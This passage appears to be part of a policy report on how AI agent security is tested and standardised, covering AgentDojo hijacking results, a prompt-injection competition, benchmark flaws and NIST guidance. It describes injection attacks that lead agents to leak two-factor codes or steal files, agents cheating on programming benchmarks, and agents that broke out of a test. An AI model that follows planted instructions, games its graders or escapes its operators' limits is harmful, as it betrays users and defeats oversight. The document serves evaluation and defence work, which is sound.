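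Adapting the attacks makes results harder to compare. When a laboratory writes new attacks for each model, the result depends partly on its red team's skill and how long the team works. Running the same attacks on every model lets others repeat the test, but favours models whose developers have trained against those attacks. In either case, the measured success rate shows only what these attackers achieved, and others with more time might do better.

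### What 25 attempts showed

CAISI also examined five injection tasks separately. They ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email, through forwarding a two-factor login code, to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. A single attempt succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When the testers made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80 percent.

An average of 80 percent is surprisingly low. If every attack had a 57 percent chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

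1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ ≈ 0.9999999993.

The attacks must therefore have differed widely in their chance of success. Even an attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in 25 attempts about 93 percent of the time, so most of the attacks that never succeeded must have had a lower chance than that. For example, if the five tasks had success rates of 95, 90, 70, 30 and 0 percent, the average would be 57 percent. After 25 attempts, the first four would almost certainly have succeeded at least once and the fifth would not, which would raise the average to 80 percent. Some of the real variation may come from the user tasks, since an injection task can be easy to carry out alongside one request and hard alongside another.

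A single average would suggest that attacks on this agent succeed slightly more than half the time. With the invented rates, four of the attacks would eventually succeed and the fifth never would. Someone deploying the agent would want to know which attacks succeed, because they differ so much in harm. CAISI found that running a malicious program was dangerous and often successful. The large data theft succeeded much less often, but a single success could be very harmful. An average gives the harmless email as much weight as either of these attacks.

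### The British collection and the DeepSeek report

The UK institute's public test collection now includes AgentDojo along with the American command-line tasks, so anyone with access to a model can run the test with a few commands. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the test's page in that collection, compares results from the new version with those on the original ranking. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they are close, with attack success rates of 8.5 and 7.3 percent. For GPT-4o the new version gives 31.4 percent and the original 47.7 percent, a difference far too large to be sampling error. It could come from the scaffold, since Inspect runs the agent and handles its tool calls in the new version, or from the tasks, since the original GPT-4o result dates from June 2024, before the American additions.

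According to the page, the stronger attacks from the joint exercise are not public and are not in the collection. Publishing them would have helped attackers and let developers train their models to resist those attacks in particular. But a company that runs the public version is testing its agent against the weaker kind of attack that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look fairly safe in 2024.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in hijacking tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one group of tests, DeepSeek's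 R1 tried to send out two-factor codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

NIST's announcement does not name AgentDojo, but some of what the hijacked agents did, such as sending phishing emails and running malware, matches the risks that the centre had added to AgentDojo eight months earlier. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* later described both projects as parts of its work on hijacking. The DeepSeek report also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

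### A public competition

A small government team can write tailored attacks for one or two models, but doing so for every leading model takes many more people. One way to find them is to offer prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute describes an early prize competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. The organisers turned the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

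Gray Swan ran a second competition in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes and help from both governments' institutes and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered office-style tools, programming, and operating a computer through its screen. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. The other nine tested only one of the two. A program usually checked the action, and an AI judge scored the agent's reply. The organisers removed the attacker's text from what the judge read, which lowers the risk, raised by AgentDojo's designers, that an attack could also manipulate the judge.

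Attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8 percent against Moonshot's Kimi K2, 1.3 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are much lower than AgentDojo's because every draft that a participant tried and abandoned counts as an attempt. Counted by scenario, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so a longer competition would probably have produced more.

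These figures are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to aim for, whereas most real attackers would have to guess. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the extra filters that often protect products. Most models ran without step-by-step reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition, although participants saw the models only under random names.

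After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The Opus figures come from only 44 attacks, but the same pattern appeared across the other models. This suggests testers short of time should develop attacks against a strong model and reuse them on weaker ones, since testing a strong model with attacks from a weak one would make it look safer than it is.

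Some attacks transferred between situations as well as models. One family of attacks used nearly identical text to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Many other attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had worked on before. The competition was too large for the organisers to run each attack several times, so some individual results depended on luck.

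CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and receives data it can use to improve its own tests. According to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, both government institutes receive the full dataset. AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the public gets the scenarios, the judging software and 95 attacks that did not work on any closed model. As with AgentDojo, the organisers released the software and kept the best attacks private.

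The competition has since become a regular event, with rounds through August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, includes it among the safety tests of a new model.

### The limits of a fixed test

Many researchers still test with the fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, although its designers hoped they would not. *SecOPD* scores its defence this way, which lets readers compare the result with earlier papers. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) also uses AgentDojo as its main test, running 13 models to find out whether security comparisons hold when the type of attack changes.

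*AutoDojo* (2026) examines how misleading it is to test defences with fixed attacks. Its software repeatedly rewrites an attack, using only whether each version succeeded, which an outside attacker could often observe too. The rewritten attacks succeeded more often against many defences that had looked strong. The defences worked much better when the user said exactly what to do, as in "pay $80 to this account", than when the user left decisions to the agent, as in "deal with whatever is in my inbox". A filter that looks for instructions has trouble with the second request because the user wants the agent to act on the contents of the emails.

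The scenarios and the scoring also have problems. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the bill-paying case as an example of a task that the attack makes impossible. The planted text can replace the contents of the bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot find out what to pay, and its utility under attack falls. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises AgentDojo and similar tests for all-or-nothing checks, and recommends examining everything the agent did. The hotel attack on GPT-4o supports this criticism, since an agent that emails out a user's personal information has done harm even if it never books the room.

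### What CAISI kept, and the missing pass mark

By July 2026 CAISI had its own private hijacking test, HijackEval, which it used in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI does not describe HijackEval as a version of AgentDojo, but the format is similar. An agent works in a simulated office, and the testers plant attacks in its emails, calendar and documents. They also record whether the agent carried out only part of the attacker's task.

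CAISI's method reflects what it learned in 2025. For each model, CAISI tries 31 public attacks on one set of cases, picks the most effective, and measures it on a separate set. An automated system then writes new attacks tailored to the model. The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, so a test that stopped there would have given it a perfect score. Against the tailored attacks, it held out longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as long as the closed American models. That comparison covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the text, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

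CAISI did not say how robust an agent must be, and neither AgentDojo nor the competition set a pass mark. One would be difficult to set because the results depend on which attacks are used. If a buyer in 2024 had accepted any agent with an attack success rate below 15 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed with the old attacks and failed badly with the new ones. A limit would also have to specify the type of harm and the number of attempts, since the same Opus 4.5 results can be reported as attacks succeeding in 0.5 percent of attempts or in 13 of 37 scenarios.

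CAISI's charts for the tailored attacks are closer to what a buyer could use. They show how the success rate rises as the automated system tries more attacks, so a contract could require an agent to withstand, say, 500 attacks without leaking a customer's data. But the same agent would fail sooner against a better attacking system, so the contract would have to name a particular version of that system. Developers could then train their agents to resist that version.

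## How security research sets the questions that standards answer

CAISI, the American testing centre, could build on AgentDojo because researchers had already described and named agent hijacking and worked out how to measure it. Security ideas usually reach a standards body after researchers identify a threat, agree on terms for it, propose measurements, and submit evidence when an agency formally requests it. These stages overlap, and some people take part in several. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote CAISI's account of cheating agents, also co-wrote, with three others, its summary of the evidence it collected in 2026.

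### An agenda without a ranking

In June 2025, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves published *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, which lists the work they thought researchers and engineers still had to do to secure AI agents. Their employers (the security company Palo Alto Networks, the research organisation RAND and the funder Schmidt Sciences) had invited experts from industry and universities to a workshop. Participants spent much of it in groups discussing how agents are built, how to measure their security, and how attackers' methods will change. The organisers asked each group which technical limits were holding back progress.

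The resulting agenda covers protecting agents from outsiders, protecting a user's assets and goals from the user's own agent, and protecting everyone else from agents built to attack. Each of these three aims comes with proposed actions, labelled as open problems or as needs for research, engineering or communication. The organisers had also asked which limits were most important and which would be easiest to fix, but Nichols and colleagues say the workshop set no priorities. The agenda therefore gave officials a long list of options without showing which to standardise first.

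Participants repeatedly asked for a standard, configurable simulation, either public or easy to reproduce, in which any developer could test an agent inside a realistic company network, cloud server, phone or power grid. This test bed was the closest they came to a shared priority. Nichols and colleagues concede that "standardised evaluation" sounds ironic in a field with hundreds of benchmarks, and that accurate models of some systems, such as power grid controls, are hard to obtain. A shared test bed would give every laboratory the same environment and starting state, but laboratories could still choose different attacks, and that choice greatly affected AgentDojo's results.

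They also proposed a bill of materials for agents. Software companies already use such lists to record a program's components, so that users can check whether they are affected when someone finds a flaw in one. An agent's list might name its model, tools, permissions and safety settings. Nichols and colleagues want the list's drafters to tie each entry to a security purpose, such as tracking vulnerabilities or tracing where data came from.

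Each part of an agent has its own versions, and the agent's memory changes as people use it, so two agents with identical parts lists may behave differently. Nichols and colleagues suggest adding standard behavioural tests, which could at least show when the agents' behaviour has diverged. The list would also help evaluators by recording exactly which agent received a score.

### What CAISI asked

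On 8 January 2026, CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which invited written evidence by 9 March. When it announced the request, NIST (2026) said the replies would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own evaluations, though the agency does not have to follow the advice it receives.

CAISI limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It named three sources of risk. Attackers can tamper with the data a model reads or learns from. Someone can plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. And a model that nobody has tampered with can still do damage, for instance by exploiting a loophole in its instructions.

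Four of the 24 questions were about assessment. CAISI asked how developers could find weaknesses while building an agent and detect incidents after releasing it, and how mature those methods were. It asked how anyone could assess a particular agent, since not every threat applies to every system. It also asked what documentation model developers could pass on to companies that build agents with their models, whether disclosing some of it would create new vulnerabilities, and how good the documentation for users was. CAISI did not ask in any of the 24 questions how often an attack may succeed before an agent is too risky to use, so it was not gathering evidence for a pass mark.

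It is unclear whether the 2025 agenda influenced the request, which cites only NIST's own documents, starting with CAISI's work on AgentDojo. However, the question about developers' documentation overlaps considerably with the proposed bill of materials.

### Where the replies agreed and differed

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies from AI developers, security firms, banks, trade associations and research groups. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of starting a new one. They broadly treated indirect prompt injection as the main threat. Several argued that training a model to resist it is not enough, and that an agent also needs at least one fixed control outside the model. For example, a bank might block any transfer above $500 that an agent requests unless a person has approved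 it.

If an agent's safety depends partly on controls outside the model, testing the model alone can understate how safe the finished product is, while testing it with those controls in place reveals little about the same model in another product.

In CAISI's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

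The replies differed more on what NIST should produce. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, while trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that did not prescribe particular solutions. The *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, treats the difficulty of evaluating agents as a reason for rigorous guidance. Anthropic (2026) warned that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. It also complained that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving, which leaves companies in regulated sectors unable to decide which risks to accept. NIST could reconcile these positions by standardising how to measure hijacking and letting developers choose how to prevent it.

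Commenters also had different dangers in mind. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, discussed backdoors and pointed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, including those that arise when many agents interact. An agency worried about backdoors needs tests that search a single model for hidden triggers, but those tests would miss a failure that appears only when several agents work together.

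Some companies recommended the kind of product they sell. Okta, which manages digital identities, wants agents to have digital identities. Wallsten and Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses will become the default, giving its creator a lasting advantage. They doubt that one company could dictate the whole framework, because the replies came from firms in many parts of the market. But they expect even a voluntary standard to become hard to refuse once insurers and government buyers adopt it and courts use it to judge negligence.

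According to Wallsten and Lam, only one reply directly raised the effect on competition. ACT, an association of app developers, said that guidance written with the largest companies' resources in mind could shut out small ones. Testing methods carry the same risk, because a small developer can run AgentDojo's public attacks cheaply but may struggle to pay for hundreds of new attacks tailored to its agent.

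### Vocabulary before tests

NIST has worked on the vocabulary of attacks on AI for seven years. The first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), came out in October 2019, and a new draft replaced it in March 2023. The first finished edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), followed a year later, and Vassilev and colleagues (2025) updated it in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) for comment until 18 December.

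The new draft concentrates on attacks on agents. It classifies each attack by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life when it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories matter when people compare test results. Participants in Gray Swan's competition, for example, could see more than most real attackers would. If a laboratory describes the attacker's knowledge in standard terms, readers can see when its hijacking rate and someone else's were measured against different kinds of attackers.

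Some attacks fit more than one category. Anthropic gives the example of an outside tool that its operator changes after a customer has approved it. The altered tool can run harmful code and feed the model false instructions. If one laboratory counts this as a supply chain attack and another as prompt injection, their totals for prompt injection will cover different sets of attacks.

NIST (2026) says the draft has a separate index of attacks on agents, which allows precise references to individual entries. The agency intends the vocabulary to inform later standards and practice guides. A committee writing a test standard could then cite the index to list the attacks a test must cover, instead of redefining them.

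Researchers influence this vocabulary directly, since the draft's five authors include people from Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the company ElevenLabs. Definitions are easier to agree on than tests. A company can accept NIST's definition of hijacking without accepting any limit on how often hijacking attempts on its agent may succeed. That is probably one reason NIST has official terms for these attacks while CAISI's hijacking tests are still optional for everyone else.

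### When the benchmark is the weak point

Agreed terms are of limited use if the tests are unsound. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should treat a security benchmark as a system under attack by the agent they are testing. The skill at finding weaknesses that helps an agent do the task also helps it cheat, and it may find exploiting the benchmark's software easier than doing the task. The article came out of a research workshop in April 2026 and relies on other people's experiments. It sorts the weaknesses of current benchmarks into three classes.

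The first is vulnerabilities in the benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents exploited SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two programming benchmarks, with a 100 percent success rate. Evaluators had encouraged those agents to look for exploits, so the audit measured how easy the benchmarks are to exploit. CAISI's much lower figures for SWE-bench Verified measure how often earlier models cheated successfully without encouragement. If a standard tied contracts to scores, the audit's figure would be more worrying, because a developer would have more to gain from an agent that cheats.

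Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from the answers and the grader. They also recommend planting "canaries", hidden values that an agent has no legitimate reason to read, so that a canary in its output shows it accessed something it shouldn't have. Before using a benchmark, evaluators could have other agents attack it, and treat it as secure enough if $10,000 of computing fails to break it. A standard could easily specify such a budget, but the same money will buy a stronger attack next year, so evaluators would have to repeat the check.

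The second class is staleness. Researchers used network intrusion data from the early 1990s for over a decade, although it was obsolete within two years. Security benchmarks age especially quickly because developers fix the flaws they contain, and new models are trained on descriptions of the fixes. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed for comparison over time and regularly replacing the rest. Agents could write the new tasks, though they might share blind spots with the agents taking the test.

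In June, NIST (2026) announced a related result about defences, a mathematical proof that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof is based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The practical lesson for a standards committee is to specify how evaluators choose and replace tasks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues call the third class runtime uncertainty. It covers variation between runs, as well as the code that agents write and the outside sources they consult, both of which can distort a result. In one hypothetical example, an agent writes a program to search for flaws in some software. The program crashes because of its own bug, and the grader credits the agent with discovering a flaw in the software. They propose repeating runs, reporting the worst results along with the average, and recording from outside the agent's environment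 what it did and where its information came from. This would take a lot of work, and they accept that some uncertainty would remain.

### Why security has moved faster

Before AI agents arrived, NIST already published catalogues of computer security controls and guides to handling incidents, and companies employed people to apply them. That is why so many commenters could ask NIST to extend its existing publications. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has published a broader research agenda on governing agents. Its 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones cover agents' capabilities and effects on society as well as their risks. For many questions that broad, it isn't obvious which existing committee or profession, if any, should receive the answers.

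An attacker also makes a test easier to design. In AgentDojo's bank, the test can check whether the money reached the attacker's account. An identifiable enemy also makes the problem easier to explain to politicians, as in FDD's references to Chinese hackers. But the attackers are still partly hypothetical. Anthropic told CAISI that most attackers currently make more money from phishing and ransomware than they could by targeting agents, and that its own list of threats came from research, not observed incidents.

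Security standards have political support from people who want AI adopted faster. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) argues that government offices are slow to use agents because of legitimate security concerns, and that strong standards would speed adoption. CAISI gave similar reasons for its request. The Future of Life Institute, which has very different reasons for caring about agents, also welcomed the request.

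### Harm without an attacker

Critics object that this focus neglects agents that do harm without anyone attacking them. Anthropic's reply to CAISI describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user wants to delete only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. The agent has permission to delete emails and is trying to follow the user's instruction.

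NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on someone acting "without lawful authority", so it arguably doesn't cover this case. Anthropic notes that all seven examples in NIST's incident guide begin with "an attacker", and that the 2025 taxonomy leaves out failures caused by design flaws. Anthropic wants NIST to develop terms for such failures first, because the failures are hard to measure or regulate without them. It also says that nothing malfunctioned in cases like the deleted emails, though the user might disagree.

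Wallsten and Lam report that Princeton researchers told CAISI that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time, far more often than today's agents do. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails no more than once in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 3,000 successes in a row. For one failure in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000. A security researcher can demonstrate a serious weakness with one successful attack, which helps explain why security findings reach officials sooner than reliability findings.

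Supporters of NIST's approach can reply that its work already extends beyond attacks. The 2026 request covered harm from models that nobody had tampered with. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists malfunctions and unintended actions among its subjects. In July 2026 AI agents broke out of a test, and in October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

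US agencies' guidance on incident response for AI agents uses the term "control incident" for harm without an attacker, seven months after Anthropic asked the government for such a term. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break limits set by its operator. Actions that result from hijacking don't count. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices, from preparation to reporting, including testing the controls on agents before relying on them.

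Three months is fast compared with the four years or more NIST took to turn its first draft taxonomy into a finished edition. The agencies had a head start because the workshop took place two months before the break-out and the guidance borrows from NIST's existing advice on cybersecurity incidents. The July incident probably sped up work that had already begun and directed it towards training and testing, where the break-out had happened.

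This reply only partly answers the objection. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it concerns agents that break through their operators' limits, so it doesn't cover an agent that books the wrong flight one time in 20. NIST still lists the revision of its general incident guide as future work. Some security measures do protect against mistakes as well as attacks. For example, if an agent needs approval to delete more than 50 emails at once, the user is safer whether the agent has been hijacked or has misread the request.

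## How government institutes turn practice into guidelines

A NIST guideline on testing AI usually starts with tests its own staff have run. NIST then holds workshops, publishes a draft for public comment, revises it and issues a final version. NIST decides what to change, and no committee votes on the result.

Some documents skip part of this process. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) came out as version 1.0 three months after AI agents broke out of a test, and the testing centre's news page lists no earlier public draft. NIST AI 800-2, a guideline on benchmark tests, is going through the longer process, and NIST has apparently not finished it.

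### The draft of January 2026

CAISI published the first draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices reflect the centre's experience evaluating leading models with American AI companies, along with measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tests of general programming, reasoning and mathematics skills alongside the centre's security tests and its evaluations of Chinese models.

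In December 2025 the centre had also hosted a workshop in San Diego, where foreign government institutes and companies discussed good practice in automated testing. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. The workshop probably built support for practices the centre was already writing down as much as it supplied new ones.

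AI 800-2 covers tests that use a fixed set of tasks and an automatic grader. Its first group of practices is about stating what the evaluation should measure and picking benchmarks that measure it. The second is about running the test, which includes designing the procedure, tracking results and looking for bugs. The third is about analysis and reporting, where evaluators should estimate the uncertainty in their scores, share details and data, and claim no more than the results support.

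Someone testing the flight-booking agent might first write down the aim, which is to learn whether the agent can stay within a budget on an unfamiliar site. That would rule out a benchmark made up only of questions about which flight is cheapest. The evaluator would run a few trial bookings to find faults in the mock site, then test the agent and report a score with a margin of error, such as 60 percent on these 100 bookings, rather than claim that the agent "can book travel".

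The draft's practices also apply to agents, although its title mentions only language models. It treats the scaffold as a test setting, along with limits on time, cost and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The draft focuses on what a system can do, but notes that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. When an agent acts unattended, how often it fails matters at least as much as what it can do at its best.

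### One comment, and no final text

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a main aim of testing. They started from NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, which names "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. They tied their requests to the draft's numbered practices, which would let NIST adopt some requests and reject others.

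| Subject | January draft | Princeton's request |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per task | A setting that trades cost against uncertainty | A basic requirement (they used five runs) |
| Changed conditions | Mentions checking how sensitive results are | Systematically vary wording, data formats and tool failures |
| The agent's confidence | Absent | Compare stated confidence with actual success |
| Worst cases | An emerging practice when setting aims | Report the worst outcomes and how severe failures were |
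| Transcripts | Publishing them is an emerging practice | Treat them as a prerequisite for judging safety |

They also want evaluators to say whether an agent will work alone or assist a person. An agent with 90 percent accuracy may be good enough to assist someone who checks its work, but not to work alone.

NIST may hesitate to recommend repeated runs and reworded tasks because of their cost. If a laboratory runs each of 100 tasks five times, then does the same with five rewordings of each task, it needs 3,000 runs instead of 100. At $2 a run, the bill rises from $200 to $6,000. Controlling cost is one of the draft's design principles. NIST could compromise by recommending repeated runs only for agents that will act unattended.

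By early December 2026, eight months after comments closed, NIST had listed no final version on the centre's news page, so nobody outside the agency could tell whether the Princeton request had succeeded. The centre said it did not plan to publish the comments, so when a final version appears, readers will be able to match a change to a request only if the commenters published the request themselves, as the Princeton group did.

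Guidelines can remain drafts for a long time. AI 800-1, an earlier guideline on the misuse of powerful models, reached a second public draft in January 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), and the news page shows no final version of it either.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026, while comments on AI 800-2 were still open, the centre launched a programme specifically for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three pillars:

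- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also works to keep the United States influential in international standards bodies.
- **Community-led protocols.** NIST tries to remove obstacles to agents working together, and the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects.
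- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that could inform protocols and help consumers compare products.

By December the programme had mostly gathered opinions. It took over the January request for evidence on agent security, and CAISI summarised the replies. It also invited comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and permissions, and planned listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption in particular industries. NIST staff have continued the identity work in a series of blog posts, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The centre's news page lists no standard or finished guideline under the Initiative's name. Yet the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) lists standardised evaluation among the most repeated requests in the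 security replies.

Some websites misdescribe the Initiative. Meta Intelligence includes it in a table of NIST "standards documents", although it is a programme. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists stakeholder engagement as the third pillar and leaves out open-source protocols. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promised only "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the months ahead, without titles or dates. The Initiative has no requirements yet, so vendors cannot accurately advertise compliance with it.

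Other parts of NIST are working on agent tests. One team is building "measurement probes", automated checks that run inside an agent's workflow. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* gives the example of an agent that writes research reports. An AI judge compares each cited claim with its source and looks for exaggeration, such as "suggests" turning into "proves". In August, NIST announced a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents.

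### Uplift studies and blind tests

CAISI said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. NIST released the next one, SP 2400-801, as a draft on 24 November 2026 and allowed 90 days for comments. It concerns uplift, or how much an AI model helps people complete a task, which matters most when the task is harmful. Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using internet search, and 45 of another 100 complete it when they also have an AI model. The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points, so even with 200 volunteers it is unclear whether the model makes a trivial difference or a large one.

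NIST runs the tests itself in its AI Technology Evaluation, a blind testing programme of July 2026, using data it keeps from developers. The programme will grow in four phases, according to PYMNTS, starting with a limited number of outside models and tasks. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results because they are based on so few datasets. Developers cannot choose an easy test, but participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can decline to take part.

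### The guideline abroad

The draft of AI 800-2 has already influenced testing outside the United States. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 it published points its members agreed on, such as stating a test's purpose before running it and reporting enough detail for others to repeat it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to test whole AI systems, rather than models, among the open questions.

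In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, for third-party evaluators. It builds on AI 800-2, follows the same order and links to the January draft. It adds more guidance on elicitation and a position on how strictly to fix a test's settings. Evaluators should score every model's answers the same way, but may adapt the prompts when they want to know the best each model can do. The document leaves out how to interpret results.

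It also leaves out agent tests. The Network says that many of its practices apply to these tests, but that the tests raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and the isolated environments in which agents run. It refers readers with those questions to AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR, and papers by Zhu and colleagues and by Rabanser and colleagues. The Rabanser paper is the research behind the Princeton comment. Government institutes were therefore recommending the paper to evaluators before NIST had announced whether it would adopt the paper's main proposal.

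The Network says it kept the scope narrow because new evaluators will probably run automated tests of models first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will give agents particular attention in their next documents.

### What nine institutes found when they tested agents together

The members had already published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and the third was devoted to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the work of institutes from every member except the United States. Some countries brought in outside researchers. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names five groups that helped, including a university institute and a security company.

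Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most tasks came from public research benchmarks, including 13 from AgentDojo that the French institute contributed. Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones about fraud. Some tasks were direct requests for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others had an attacker's instructions hidden in a file. The rest were harmless requests that were easy to handle badly, such as posting a set of tweets when one contained a password.

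The larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These figures reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on the tasks that were easy to handle badly, if it could not work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks went wrong in execution, so an agent that was only bad at carrying out tasks could appear unsafe. Each model was also run only once per language.

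Grading was also difficult. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reported that two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators marked it as a failure, but some of the AI judges passed it. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it.

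The UK institute led the other half, on hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two other models on the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode, all starting with the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed the settings to see which ones affected the results. South Korea and France tried variations of their own on the fraud and leak tasks.

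| Institutes | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Australia, EU AI Office | Temperature | One model did worse as it rose; the other barely changed |
| UK, Australia, EU AI Office | Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| UK, Australia, EU AI Office | One tool or prompt at a time | No significant effect on overall success |
| South Korea | Temperature, from 0 to 1 | No significant effect on safety |
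| South Korea | Model size | Larger models usually passed more often, with one exception in fraud |
| France | Model and the judge's instructions | A trial that showed the new instructions could work |

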